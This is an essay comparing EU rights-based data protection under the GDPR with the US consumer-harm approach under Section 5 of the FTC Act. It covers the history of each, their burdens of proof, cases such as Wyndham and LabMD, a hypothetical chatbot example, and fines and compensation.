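# Rights-based and consumer-harm legal foundations for governing advanced AI

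## What do the two legal foundations mean, and where do they come from?

Governments that regulate personal data, and increasingly those that regulate artificial intelligence (AI), mostly build on one of two legal foundations. A rights-based foundation derives duties from a person's fundamental rights, and those duties apply whether or not anyone is harmed. The main example is the data protection law of the European Union (EU). A consumer-harm foundation applies when a business practice deceives or injures consumers. The main example is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act in the United States. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, enforces it. Both foundations developed around commerce and record keeping, long before anyone had to apply them to an AI system that damages a bystander or a public institution.

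Suppose a company copies the names, photographs and job histories of a million people from public web pages into its own database without asking permission. The data never leak, and nobody loses money. In the EU, the company needs one of the six lawful bases in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), such as consent or its own legitimate interests. Without one, the copying breaks the law, and a regulator can act on that alone. In the United States, the company may generally go ahead unless a specific statute prohibits it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would look for a broken promise or an injured consumer and would struggle to find either, since the people in the database never dealt with the company. Krishnamurthy (2020), in *A Tale of Two Privacy Laws*, attributes the difference to European law prohibiting the processing of personal data with listed exceptions, while most American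 law allows it unless it is specifically prohibited.

### Four points of difference

| | Rights-based foundation | Consumer-harm foundation |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it protects | The data subject: the identified or identifiable living person whom the data are about | The consumer: a person who deals with businesses in a market |
| What triggers it | Any processing of personal data | A practice that deceives consumers or injures them |
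| Who must prove what | The firm must be able to show that it complied | The FTC must show deception or unfairness; a private claimant in federal court must show concrete harm |
| Who enforces it | An independent data protection authority in each EU country, and courts | The FTC, state attorneys general and, under some statutes, the consumer |

American law's focus on the "consumer" limits its protection more than it may seem to. Schwartz and Peifer (2017), in *Transatlantic Data Privacy Law*, point out that federal privacy statutes tend to protect a person in one commercial role, such as the "subscriber" of a cable company, the "customer" of a telephone company, or the renter of a video. Under European law, a data subject needs no such relationship with the firm.

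The EU's Court of Justice has twice held that a person does not need to show harm to trigger rights-based protection. In *Google Spain* (2014), the "right to be forgotten" case, it held that a person's claim against a search engine does not depend on whether the search result harms them. In *Schrems* (2015), it held that an interference with privacy exists even if the information is not sensitive and the person has suffered no adverse consequences.

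The US Supreme Court took the opposite approach in *Spokeo v. Robins* (2016). Thomas Robins sued a people-search website under a credit reporting statute that fixes damages in advance. The court held that a breach of the statute alone did not give him standing, the legal entitlement to bring a claim. He also had to show a concrete injury. An appeals court later found that he had, because the site had his age, marital status, education and employment history wrong, which could have hurt his job prospects.

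That rule binds private claimants, but the FTC can act against a statement that is likely to mislead or a practice that is likely to injure. The harm in "consumer-harm" may therefore not have happened yet, but the agency must still identify it and connect it to consumers.

### From the European Convention to the GDPR

The European tradition begins with the experience of fascism. Italy in 1947 and Germany in 1949 wrote human dignity into their new constitutions, and in 1950 the members of the Council of Europe, a body separate from today's EU, signed the European Convention on Human Rights. Article 8 of the Convention gives everyone a right to respect for private and family life. It does not mention data, but the European Court of Human Rights interpreted it case by case to cover data. In *Copland v. United Kingdom* (2007), for example, the court held that Article 8 covers the secret collection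 of information about a person's telephone, e-mail and internet use.

National lawmakers and judges had acted earlier. The French parliament treated computing as a danger to human identity and individual liberties in its 1978 data protection act. In a 1983 ruling on a census, Germany's Constitutional Court recognised a right to "informational self-determination" and reasoned that unchecked data processing threatens democratic participation as well as the individual.

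The EU's Data Protection Directive of 1995 had a market aim as well as a rights aim from the start. Differences between national rules were obstructing the movement of data within the common market. The directive set a high common level of protection, and in return data could flow freely between member states.

The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights became binding in 2009. Article 7 protects private life, much as the Convention does. Article 8 adds a separate right to the protection of personal data. Data must be processed fairly, for specified purposes, and with consent or another legitimate basis in law. People have a right to see and correct their data, and an independent authority must check compliance. Bills of rights rarely provide for their own regulator, and because the Charter does, EU lawmakers cannot simply abolish the data protection authorities or put them under political control.

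The GDPR, which has applied since May 2018, replaced the directive. As a regulation, it binds firms directly, whereas a directive requires member states to pass their own laws. Schwartz and Peifer see the choice of a regulation as a sign of the data subject's high status, because the EU has usually protected ordinary consumers through directives.

### From unfair competition to consumer injury

The American consumer-harm foundation grew out of efforts to control monopolies. Congress created the FTC in 1914 to police "unfair methods of competition", which benefited consumers only indirectly. In 1931, the Supreme Court set aside an FTC order against the seller of a supposed obesity cure because the agency had not shown that the misleading advertisements hurt any competitor. Congress responded in 1938 by adding "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" to Section 5 of the FTC Act, which allowed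 the agency to act when a practice injured buyers, even if it hurt no competitor.

In the 1970s the FTC interpreted the word "unfair" broadly, proposing among other things to restrict television advertising aimed at children. Businesses and Congress objected. In a 1980 policy statement the agency tied unfairness to consumer injury, and in a second statement, in 1983, it defined deception as a material claim, omission or practice likely to mislead a consumer who acts reasonably. Congress wrote the unfairness test into statute in 1994, requiring a substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh.

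The 1994 statute also bars the FTC from using public policy as the primary basis for finding a practice unfair, though public policy can count as evidence. A practice that offends a constitutional value but injures no consumer is therefore not unfair under the statute. The two foundations differ most at this point in their history, because Congress ruled out the kind of reasoning on which *Google Spain* and *Schrems* rest.

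None of these texts deals specifically with privacy. The FTC applied them to personal data mainly through the concept of deception. It treats a company's privacy policy as notice and the customer's decision to hand over data as consent to that policy, so a company that then departs from its policy has deceived the customer. Schwartz and Peifer call this consent a legal fiction because hardly anyone reads the policies.

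### The 1973 report

The two lines also share an ancestor. In 1972 the US Department of Health, Education, and Welfare (HEW) asked a committee to study what computers were doing to records about people. Its members included lawyers, social service managers, state legislators and a union official, under the chairmanship of Willis Ware of the RAND Corporation. Most of them felt no great urgency at first. They changed their minds after hearing more than 100 witnesses and reading similar studies from Canada, Britain and Sweden. HEW's *Records, Computers and the Rights of Citizens*, which the committee completed in 1973, proposes five principles:

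- No organisation may keep a system of personal records whose existence is secret.
- A person must be able to find out what a record contains and how the organisation uses it.
- A person must be able to stop information given for one purpose from serving another without consent.
- A person must be able to correct a record.
- An organisation must make sure that its data are reliable for their intended use, and must guard against misuse.

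The committee wanted Congress to turn these principles into a code with criminal penalties and civil remedies. A breach would count as an "unfair information practice". The design is closer to the GDPR than to Section 5, whose wording the phrase resembles, because breaking a safeguard would be a violation even without proof of injury.

Congress followed the recommendations closely in the Privacy Act of 1974, but applied them only to federal agencies. *Data Management Law for the 2020s* (Pałka, 2020) argues that the fuller version reached the 1995 directive and the GDPR through the 1980 guidelines of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and then the Council of Europe's 1981 data protection treaty, known as Convention 108. The paper's best evidence is that the Council of Europe's resolutions of 1973 and 1974 used the terms "personal information" and "individuals", but its 1981 treaty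 used "personal data" and "data subjects", as the American committee had done.

Pałka concedes that direct American influence on Convention 108 is hard to prove. The German state of Hesse passed a data protection act in 1970 and Sweden passed one in 1973, so Europeans hardly needed to get the idea from the United States. Shared ideas and borrowing in both directions fit the record better than a single American origin.

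His other claim, which is more important for AI, is that the committee had worried about society as well as the individual, but the American and European models that followed centred on the individual. The committee feared that organisations would gain power to steer people's behaviour and that engineers would treat questions of social policy as technical ones. It wanted public notice of what each system did to inform a political debate about acceptable uses. In the United States that notice became a privacy policy for each customer to accept, while in Europe human rights lawyers built the rules around the individual data subject. Pałka concludes that both models overlook the harm one person's disclosure does to others, for instance when a company uses my data to infer something about you.

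### The rights holder and the privacy consumer

Schwartz and Peifer contrast the two legal systems by the role each gives the individual. In Europe, the individual is a data subject whose fundamental rights apply against private companies as well as the state. When these rights conflict with another interest, courts ask whether the same benefit could have been achieved with less intrusion on privacy. In *Google Spain*, the search engine's economic interest alone did not justify interfering with those rights. Data subjects also cannot sell or waive some protections, on the theory that a market in them would harm self-government as well as the seller.

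US law treats people as "privacy consumers" who trade data for services, and it checks that the trade is fair. The US Constitution restrains government, not private companies. When it does affect commercial data, it often favours the companies. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), for example, the Supreme Court used the free speech clause to strike down a Vermont law that had stopped pharmacies from selling records of what individual doctors prescribed.

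The legal scholar Anu Bradford extended the contrast to digital regulation in general in *Digital Empires* (2023), which distinguishes a rights-driven European model, a market-driven American one and a state-driven Chinese one. Even in Bradford's account, the European model rests on more than rights. Bradford describes its foundation as "fundamental rights and the notion of a fair marketplace", in a passage quoted by Mei and Sag (2025) in *The Illusion of Rights-Based AI Regulation*.

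### Is European law really about rights?

Mei and Sag regard Bradford's account as academic orthodoxy and reject it. In their view, EU digital law manages risk and keeps institutions stable, and draws its legitimacy from the language of rights. To support this, they argue that European politics since the Peace of Westphalia in 1648 has been about balancing fragmented powers against each other, and that a union of sovereign states needs equilibrium more than universal principles. As further support, they compare EU and US rules on data privacy, cybersecurity, healthcare, labour and misinformation.

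The comparison of EU and American law is the stronger half of Mei and Sag's case. EU cybersecurity law makes firms manage risks and report incidents, and individual rights play little part in it. The usual roles reverse on misinformation, where the American right to free speech blocks most regulation while EU lawmakers restrict harmful falsehoods to protect public order. Mei and Sag are weaker on privacy, the hardest field for their argument. They trace European privacy law to the memory of the Gestapo and the informers of the Eastern bloc, and conclude that the rights are merely tools for containing state and corporate power. But people have generally wanted fundamental rights in order to contain power, and that practical purpose does not make them any less rights.

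The cases in which rights got in the way of stability are stronger evidence against the view that rights are only cover for risk management. In 2014 the Court of Justice annulled the EU's own Data Retention Directive, which had required telecommunications companies to store records of everyone's communications for use against serious crime. A year later, in *Schrems*, it struck down the Safe Harbor arrangement, on which much transatlantic trade depended. If rights were only cover, it is hard to see why judges would use them to strike down a security measure and a trade arrangement, when doing so was a considerable setback for the institutions that had made both.

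The objection concerns motives, so much of the contrast still holds. Mei and Sag accept that the EU regulates data privacy far more heavily than the United States, and they do not dispute the standard description of how each system works. A firm in Europe needs a lawful basis to process personal data, whatever the drafters' motives were. But not all EU digital law is rights-based. Some of it is better described as public-risk regulation, which imposes duties because an activity is dangerous to the public, whether or not it has infringed a right or injured a consumer. The EU's AI Act of 2024 combines product safety rules with the protection of fundamental rights, so data protection law is the clearer example of the rights-based foundation.

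Mei and Sag are also right that a law should not be presumed better because it uses the language of rights. Krishnamurthy takes a similar position based on human rights law. He argues that the GDPR is neither necessary nor sufficient to secure the right to privacy in the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the main UN treaty on such rights, and that a set of sector-specific laws could secure it if their combined coverage were broad enough. He thinks the United States has not yet achieved this with respect to private companies.

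The EU and the United States both mix the two foundations. The EU has had a directive against unfair consumer contract terms since 1993, to which the GDPR refers, and one against misleading and other unfair commercial practices since 2005. Rustad and Koenig, in *Towards a Global Data Privacy Standard*, see each side moving toward the other. The GDPR adopted American legal tools such as deterrent fines, collective lawsuits and notification of data breaches, while California passed a privacy act in 2018 that parallels the GDPR. The borrowing is clearer in remedies and individual rights than in whether companies may use personal data by default. Krishnamurthy notes that the California act still let companies collect and use personal data unless a specific rule forbade it. In 2020, California's voters approved a requirement that companies collect only what is reasonably necessary and proportionate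 to their purpose, but companies there still don't need a lawful basis before collecting or using personal data.

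## What has to be proved before each one applies?

European firms bear most of the burden of proof because they need a lawful basis. A data protection authority has to establish that a company processed personal data, and the company then has to show that it was entitled to do so. In the United States, the burden stays with the FTC.

### Lawful processing under the GDPR

The GDPR covers "personal data", meaning any information that relates to an identified or identifiable person. The Court of Justice reads this definition broadly. In *Breyer* (2016), it held that a visitor's IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection, can be personal data even for a website operator that does not know the visitor's name, if the operator has a legal way to identify the visitor using the internet provider's records. In *Nowak* (2017), it held that a candidate's answers in an accountancy exam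 and the examiner's comments on them are personal data. Information that is already public can also be personal data. In *Satamedia* (2008), the court applied data protection law to companies that republished Finnish tax records that anyone could consult.

"Processing" is equally broad and includes collecting, storing, consulting and deleting data. A firm that does any of these things needs one of six lawful bases: the person's consent, a contract with that person, a legal obligation, the protection of someone's life, a public task, or the legitimate interests of the firm or a third party. For sensitive data, such as health, religion or political opinions, the firm also needs an exception, such as explicit consent.

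Even with a lawful basis, the firm must follow the principles in Article 5, which apply to every use. The firm must treat people fairly and tell them what it is doing. It must collect data for specified purposes, take no more than those purposes require, and not reuse the data for something incompatible. It must also keep the data accurate and secure, and delete them when it no longer needs them.

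Companies that cannot get consent, or would rather not ask, usually rely on legitimate interests. That basis has a three-step test:

1. **Interest:** the firm or a third party must be pursuing a lawful interest.
2. **Necessity:** the firm must need the data for that interest, with no less intrusive way of achieving it.
3. **Balancing:** the interests and fundamental rights of the people concerned must not override the firm's interest.

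The Court of Justice worked through the steps in 2024 in a case about the Dutch tennis federation, which had sold its members' details to a sports retailer and a gambling company. The court rejected the Dutch authority's argument that a purely commercial interest could never be legitimate, so the federation could pass the interest step. On necessity, the court pointed out that the federation could have asked its members first. On balancing, it told the Dutch judges to consider whether people who join a tennis club expect a gambling company to get their details, and whether the sale exposed some of them to a risk of addiction.

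Harm does therefore matter under the GDPR, but mainly as a risk that the firm must weigh before it acts. Article 83 lists the damage people suffered among the factors that determine the size of a fine, and nothing in Articles 5 or 6 makes damage a condition of a breach. (Someone who sues for compensation does have to show damage.)

Article 5 also requires the firm to "be able to demonstrate" that it complied. The Court of Justice applied this requirement in a 2023 case against Bulgaria's tax agency, after hackers had published data on millions of people. It held that a successful attack does not prove that security was inadequate, but that the agency had to prove that its security was appropriate. A regulator must still prove fault to impose a fine, because the same court held in *Deutsche Wohnen* (2023) that an authority may fine a firm only for an intentional or negligent breach.

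### The unfairness test

The FTC, by contrast, has "no authority" under 15 U.S.C. § 45(n) (2018) to declare a practice unfair unless it proves all three elements of the unfairness test.

The practice must cause **substantial injury** to consumers or be "likely to cause" it. In its policy statement on unfairness, the FTC (1980) explained that the injury is usually a loss of money, though unwarranted health and safety risks also count. Emotional harm ordinarily does not. In a footnote that later became important, the FTC added that an injury can be substantial if it does a small harm to many people or "raises a significant risk of concrete harm".

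The FTC must show that the injury was **not reasonably avoidable** by consumers. It generally expects consumers to protect themselves by choosing among products. It steps in when a seller obstructs that choice, for instance by dismantling a household appliance for "inspection" and refusing to reassemble it until the owner signs a service contract. Hidden data collection meets this element fairly easily. *The Law and Economics of Privacy* (Gilman and Wagman, 2024) cites the FTC's case against DesignerWare, whose software gathered financial, medical and location data from rented computers. Renters could not avoid the software because they could not see it. A clearly marked opt-out would make the element much harder to prove.

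The FTC must show that the practice's **benefits to consumers or to competition do not outweigh the injury**. Under the 1980 statement, the FTC also considers the burdens a remedy would place on society, including paperwork and weaker incentives to innovate.

The FTC once believed that a sufficiently clear public policy could decide an unfairness case by itself. Its example was a mail-order firm that sued customers in courts too far away for them to attend, which the agency had found unfair by analogy with the constitutional guarantee of due process. Congress has since ruled out public policy as the primary basis for a finding of unfairness, so today the FTC would have to show how the distant lawsuits harmed the customers.

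### The deception test and broken promises

Deception is an independent ground for a case, as the privacy scholar Daniel Solove (2015) points out, and it is much easier to prove. The FTC's policy statement on deception (1983) sets out three elements. First, a statement, omission or practice must be likely to mislead. Second, the agency judges it from the viewpoint of a consumer acting reasonably, so a baker may sell "Danish pastry" made in America. If the seller targets a particular group, such as the terminally ill, the standard is a reasonable member of that group. Third, the claim must be material, meaning likely to affect what consumers choose or do.

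The FTC does not have to find anyone whom the company actually misled. It also does not have to prove injury separately, because a consumer who would have chosen differently is by definition injured. In the words of the 1983 statement, "injury and materiality are different names for the same concept". The FTC also presumes that express claims are material, because it assumes a company would not make them if it thought customers did not care.

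Most American privacy cases rest on broken promises because a privacy policy is a written, express claim that the FTC can compare with what the company did. The FTC doesn't have to weigh costs and benefits, or put a value on an embarrassment or a loss of control that its own 1980 statement would probably disregard. For example, Gilman and Wagman note that five firms settled charges in 2020 that they had falsely claimed on their websites to be certified under the Privacy Shield, the EU–US data transfer arrangement that replaced Safe Harbor. The FTC didn't need evidence that any customer was worse off.

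The drawback is that companies write their own promises. A firm whose policy reserves the right to do almost anything with its customers' data makes few promises it could break, and the FTC must then rely on unfairness instead.

### Wyndham and LabMD

Two data security cases tested how much injury a finding of unfairness requires. Hackers broke into the hotel group Wyndham's systems three times in 2008 and 2009. The FTC (2012) alleged that weak security had led to more than $10.6 million in fraud losses and had let the hackers send card details to a domain registered in Russia. Fortune (2015) reported that the breaches affected more than 619,000 customers. The FTC charged Wyndham with deception over the promises in its privacy policy and with unfairness over the security itself.

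Wyndham asked the courts to dismiss the unfairness charge, arguing in part that a business cannot treat its customers unfairly when criminals have victimised the business too. In *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015), the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia, unanimously rejected this argument and held that inadequate data security can be an unfair practice. The law firm Duane Morris (2015) highlighted the court's reasoning that conduct can be unfair under the statute before any injury occurs. Wyndham's broken promise still mattered to the unfairness ruling. Orrick's *Third Circuit to Wyndham Part II* (2015) describes the privacy policy as a critical factor, although the deception charge was not before the court.

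The Wyndham decision did not resolve the hard question of whether exposing data is an injury when nobody loses money. The judges had no need to decide it because Wyndham did not dispute that the FTC's allegations met the three elements of section 45(n), as the law firm Gibson Dunn (2015) noted. With fraud losses in the millions, the company would have had difficulty disputing this. It settled that December, so there was no trial.

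The case of LabMD, a small cancer-testing laboratory, raised that question. Around 2005 someone, probably the billing manager, installed the file-sharing program LimeWire on the billing manager's work computer, against company policy. For about ten months in 2007 and 2008, any of the network's millions of users could download a 1,718-page file containing the names, birth dates, social security numbers and test codes of 9,300 people. A security company called Tiversa found the file and offered to sell LabMD its services, falsely claiming that the file was spreading across the network. LabMD refused, and in 2009 Tiversa arranged for the FTC to receive the file.

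The FTC's administrative judge dismissed the case because the agency's lawyers had not shown that the exposure had injured anyone or was likely to. The commissioners overruled the judge in 2016 because they found that disclosing medical information was a harm in itself, even if intangible, and that leaving the file open to millions of strangers was likely to cause substantial injury. In its later court brief, the FTC (2017) argued that nothing in the text or history of section 45(n) excludes intangible injuries.

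In *LabMD, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (2018), the Eleventh Circuit did not rule on either ground. It assumed for the sake of argument that the lab's negligence had invaded consumers' right of privacy and was therefore unfair, but still threw out the FTC's order. The order required LabMD to run a "reasonably designed" security programme without identifying any specific practice that it had to stop. The judges considered this too vague to enforce, given penalties of up to $41,484 for each violation or day of violation.

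When an earlier panel of the same court suspended the order in 2016, it doubted that the statute covers intangible harms of this kind, and it refused to read "likely" as including something with a low likelihood. That ruling was preliminary and did not settle either point. *FTC Rebuked in LabMD Case*, an analysis by the law firm Wiley, lists the kind of injury that makes a data breach unfair among the questions the 2018 decision left unanswered.

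In *LabMD*, the Eleventh Circuit may have added a further requirement. It said that an injurious practice is unfair only if it also violates a well-established legal standard drawn from statute, the common law or the Constitution, and it found that standard in the law of negligence. According to the Washington Legal Foundation (2018), a pro-business legal group, the FTC had long held that meeting section 45(n) was enough. The court's reading is hard to reconcile with a statute that treats public policy as optional evidence. The argument has continued in the FTC's case against Kochava, a broker of phone location data. *Misinterpreting Section 5(n) of the FTC Act* (2024) is about that case.

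In Kochava, a federal judge in Idaho accepted in 2023 that an invasion of privacy, though intangible, can itself be a substantial injury. The judge still dismissed the FTC's first complaint because it alleged that buyers could use the data to follow people to clinics or places of worship, but not that there was a significant risk that they would. The judge allowed a more detailed complaint to proceed in 2024. These are rulings by a single trial judge and do not bind other courts.

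### Should a regulator have to prove harm?

Gilman and Wagman, who both used to work at the FTC, make the economic case for a harm requirement. Most uses of data bring benefits as well as costs. A firm that pays a penalty equal to the harm it causes has a reason to take precautions, but can still go ahead when the benefits are larger. Gilman and Wagman compare this to a liability rule, under which people pay for the damage they do. They prefer it for two reasons to giving consumers property rights in their data, which would require firms to get permission first. First, it is often unclear whose data they are. A "like" on a web page, for example, is the joint product of the reader and the site. Second, many people would sell their data, and research has found that an average person's data is worth quite little.

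This argument is stronger against a pure consent rule than against the GDPR. The GDPR's legitimate interests basis lets firms use data without consent. Its balancing step resembles a cost-benefit analysis, although the firm carries it out and must weigh fundamental rights.

Gilman and Wagman would accept estimates rather than exact figures, provided they show whether the harm is probably larger than the benefit. If a whole category of conduct is harmful, they would let the agency prohibit all of it. Their example is a website that posted intimate pictures of people without consent and charged victims between $499 and $2,800 to remove them. They also accept that risk can be a present injury. After the credit bureau Equifax lost the data of more than 147 million people, many spent time and money protecting themselves against identity theft that might never have happened.

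The Mercatus Center's *The Importance of Balancing Privacy with Innovation, Consumer Benefits, and Other Rights*, a 2019 submission to the FTC, opposed counting embarrassment and similar injuries as harm because no objective standard exists for measuring them. It favored having regulators act after harm has occurred, so that rules do not block useful products in advance, but conceded that this sometimes means compensating for harm that a regulator could have prevented.

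The reply is that privacy injuries are real even when nobody can price them. A patient whose employer learns of a cancer test has lost something, even if the patient loses no money. Danielle Citron and Daniel Solove argue in *Privacy Harms* (2022) that courts often overlook such injuries because they are small for each person, spread over many people, or still to come. They would drop the requirement to prove harm in lawsuits meant to deter and keep it in those meant to compensate. Gilman and Wagman's own survey of the research gives the reply some support. They report growing evidence of the costs of privacy rules and only slight evidence of the benefits, but they also describe the benefits as understudied, so low estimates of those benefits are weak evidence that they are small.

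The dispute over "likely" is partly about whether to judge the risk to each person or to everyone affected. Suppose a leak gives each person a 2% chance of identity theft. Injury to any one of them is unlikely, but across the 147 million people in the Equifax breach, the expected number of victims is about 2.9 million, and it would be odd to say that the leak was not likely to injure consumers. Across LabMD's 9,300 patients, the expected number is 186. Judging likelihood person by person would excuse practices that spread a small risk over the most people, so the FTC's reading is better for large systems. That reading still requires some evidence of the probability, which was the weak point in *LabMD*.

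Both sides accept that some privacy injuries are difficult to measure, so the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. Section 5 puts it on the FTC, which loses when the evidence is unclear, so some harmful practices will tend to continue. The GDPR makes the firm lose in those cases, which will tend to stop or delay some harmless practices.

### One chatbot under both laws

Suppose a company offers a chatbot in the EU and the United States. It trains the next version on its users' conversations and on millions of web pages that name people who have never used the chatbot.

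When a company trains a chatbot on its users' conversations, the GDPR protects the users and anyone they mention, such as a colleague whose illness a user asks about. The company must show a lawful basis for the training as well as for answering the original question. It would struggle to argue that its contract with users requires the training, since the chatbot can answer them without it. That leaves consent or legitimate interests. If the company relies on legitimate interests, improving the product would probably count as one. It must then explain why fewer conversations, or conversations with the names removed, would not be enough. It must also weigh its interest against those of the people affected, considering what users expected, what it told them and how easily they can object. Health details need a separate exception, most obviously explicit consent, which the company can hardly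 get from the colleague.

Section 5 protects the users as consumers, and the outcome depends largely on what the company told them. If it promised not to train on conversations, the FTC needs to show only the promise and the training. If it clearly disclosed the training, there is no deception. If it said nothing, the agency may need evidence that reasonable users assumed it would not train on their conversations. A company is also at risk if it applies a new policy to conversations it collected under an old one. In 2004 the FTC charged Gateway Learning, an education company, with unfairness for doing this with customer data. Without a broken promise or a retroactive change, the agency would have to show a substantial injury, such as the new model repeating one user's medical details to another. An opt-out setting would help the company's defence.

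Everyone named on the web pages is a data subject. The company cannot realistically ask them all for consent, so it has to rely on legitimate interests. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, accepted in a 2024 opinion that AI developers can sometimes do this. Whether they can depends largely on where the data came from, whether people could have expected the use, and what the developer did to limit it, such as leaving out certain sites. The company must be able to show its reasoning even if nobody complains. Gilman and Wagman object to such requirements because limits on data collection can be costly for models that need large datasets.

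Section 5 gives almost no protection to the people who appear on the web pages. They never dealt with the company, so it has not deceived them. To prove unfairness, the FTC would first have to establish that they count as "consumers", and then show that copying a public page substantially injured them.

**A false answer.** Suppose the finished chatbot falsely tells a user that a person named on one of those pages has a criminal conviction. The GDPR protects the person named. The authority would consider whether the company had met its duty to keep personal data accurate, and the person would not have to prove a lost job or a damaged reputation.

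The FTC would look at what the company had promised its users about accuracy. An express claim, such as a stated error rate, would be easy to test, but the meaning of vaguer marketing is disputed. In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement that treats AI companies as implying that their systems aim for the best possible output. Sayyed (2026), in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement*, objects that slogans such as "Meet your thinking partner" are ordinary sales talk, and that the 1983 statement requires evidence of how consumers understand them. The proposal also distinguishes deliberate steering of a model's answers from errors caused by the technology's limits, and an invented conviction would normally be an error of that kind. An FTC win would be on behalf of the users who relied on the answer. The person falsely described as a criminal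 would benefit only if the company improved the chatbot as a result.

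## What can regulators and injured people obtain under each?

If a chatbot falsely describes someone as a criminal, that person will probably want the company to correct the answer and pay for any damage. The GDPR lets the person sue for both, and a data protection authority can also order changes and fine the company. Only the FTC can enforce Section 5, so the person cannot sue under it, and the FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first violation. A company faces much larger payments under American law if it violates an earlier FTC order or a statute that fixes damages in advance.

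### Orders and fines under the GDPR

Article 58 of the GDPR lets each data protection authority reprimand a firm, order it to correct or erase data, suspend transfers to other countries, and ban processing temporarily or permanently. A ban can cost a company more than a fine if most of its revenue comes from the banned processing. In July 2023 the authority in Norway, which applies the GDPR without being an EU member, banned Meta for three months from targeting advertisements at Norwegian users based on their behaviour unless they consented. Meta faced a penalty of one million kroner for each day it disobeyed. That October, the European Data Protection Board instructed the Irish authority, Meta's lead regulator, to extend the ban to all the countries that apply the GDPR.

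An authority can fine a firm as well as giving it orders. Article 83 sets two ceilings:

- **€10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover**, whichever is higher, for breaches of mostly organisational duties, such as keeping data secure, keeping records and designing products to protect data.
- **€20 million or 4%**, whichever is higher, for breaches of the Article 5 principles, processing without a lawful basis, violations of people's rights, unlawful transfers abroad, and disobeying an authority's order.

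The ceiling on fines is based on the turnover of the whole corporate group, as the Court of Justice confirmed in 2025. Under Article 83(3), if a firm breaks several rules in the same or linked operations, the total fine cannot exceed the ceiling for the most serious breach. An authority therefore cannot add 2% for poor security to 4% for the lack of a lawful basis.

Authorities can impose fines well below these maximums. In April 2021, data on more than 500 million Facebook users appeared online after unknown people had scraped it (collected it automatically) from the site. The Irish authority fined Meta €265 million in 2022 for designing the site in a way that allowed this. That was about 0.2% of Meta's turnover, a little over a tenth of the maximum for that kind of breach, and about 50 cents for each person affected. In 2023 the same authority fined Meta €1.2 billion for transferring Europeans'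 data to the United States. That fine was about 1.1% of turnover, and the maximum was 4%.

### Compensation under the GDPR

The people affected receive none of the money from a fine, but Article 82 gives them a separate right to compensation for "material or non-material damage" that a breach caused. Material damage is mostly lost money. Non-material damage includes distress and loss of reputation, and courts have spent several years deciding how little of it is enough for compensation.

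The first major ruling, *Österreichische Post* (2023), concerned the Austrian postal company, which had used an algorithm to infer people's political preferences. One man sought €1,000 because he was offended and upset by the party the company had linked him with, according to the legal news service JD Supra. The Court of Justice held that to receive compensation, a claimant must prove a breach of the GDPR, some damage, and a causal link between them, but that the damage does not have to reach any level of seriousness.

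In 2024 the court accepted that merely losing control over one's data can be damage, even if nobody misuses the data. It still requires claimants to show that they suffered damage beyond the breach itself, and those who fear future misuse must show that the fear is well founded. These requirements are hard to reconcile because almost any leak takes data out of a person's control. If loss of control is enough, the need to show separate damage will exclude few victims of a leak.

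Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled in November 2024 that losing control of personal data is damage in itself. The case concerned data scraped from Facebook and published, including the claimant's name, user ID, workplace and gender. DLA Piper (2024) reports that he sought at least €1,000 and won €250 at first instance, but lost on appeal because the appeal court did not regard loss of control alone as damage. The Federal Court sent the case back. It said it would see no legal objection to an award of around €100 for the loss of control alone, as heise online's *BGH obliges Facebook to pay damages for data theft* reports. According to LexBlog, a court setting the amount should consider how sensitive the data are and whether the person can regain control of them.

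A hundred euros is hardly worth a lawsuit for one person, but the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) warns companies not to dismiss that sum, because the scraping affected six million people in Germany. If all of them claimed €100, Meta would owe €600 million, more than twice what the Irish authority fined it over the same incident.

Later rulings have mostly confirmed this position. Allnutt and Becker (2026), in *GDPR damages for loss of control in the EU*, review the main ones:

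- In *Quirin Privatbank* (September 2025), a bank employee had sent a job applicant's details to an outsider by mistake. The Court of Justice held that fear or annoyance can be damage if the claimant proves it. It also held that the bank's degree of fault must not affect the amount, because Article 82 exists to compensate and not to punish.
- In November 2025, the German Federal Court ruled for a user of a music streaming service whose data had been offered for sale on the dark web. It acknowledged that the Court of Justice's wording is inconsistent. Some judgments describe loss of control as *causing* damage and others as *constituting* it. The German judges chose the second reading because otherwise they could not say what the damage would be.
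- A court in Erfurt had asked the Court of Justice directly whether a brief loss of control counts as damage, but the referral was withdrawn in February 2026.

The Court of Justice set a limit on compensation in *Brillen Rottler GmbH & Co. KG v TC* (2026). An Austrian man had subscribed to a German optician's newsletter and, 13 days later, asked the company for a copy of his data. When it refused, he claimed at least €1,000. The company said he did this systematically to obtain compensation. The court held that people can claim compensation when a firm wrongly refuses them access to their data, but not for a loss of control over their data that they brought about themselves in order to make a claim. It left the German court to decide whether this man had done so.

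People who can show serious consequences can win much larger awards. The EU's General Court awarded €50,000 to a person whose data the EU's anti-fraud office had unlawfully disclosed. JD Supra's *GCEU Awards €50,000 in Non‑Material Damages for Unlawful OLAF Data Disclosure* reports that the claimant had lost a professorship offer and had medical evidence of harm to their health. In January 2025 the same court awarded only €400 to a man whose IP address a European Commission website had sent to Meta in the United States. Both cases fell under the separate rules for EU institutions, so they are only a rough guide to what a company would have to pay.

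Fault does not affect the amount of compensation, so a company that knowingly breaks the law owes each person no more than one that makes an honest mistake and causes the same harm. The authorities are responsible for punishment. A person can sometimes also get an injunction against further breaches. A&O Shearman notes that this depends on national law, and that a court cannot reduce the compensation because the claimant has an injunction.

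### What the FTC can obtain for a first violation

The FTC can bring a case before its own administrative judge or ask a federal court for an injunction. Most companies settle. In a consent order, a company accepts conditions, often for 20 years, without admitting that it broke the law. According to an FTC (2025) overview of the agency's powers, the agency takes public comment on a proposed administrative order for 30 days before deciding whether to make it final. Once the order is final, the company is liable for a civil penalty of up to $53,088 for each violation. The FTC last raised that maximum in January 2025.

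A violation of Section 5 normally carries no civil penalty by itself. The main exception is conduct that also breaks a specific FTC rule or another statute that provides for penalties, such as the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act. The FTC can also seek a penalty from a company that knew the agency had already found the same practice unlawful in a contested case against someone else.

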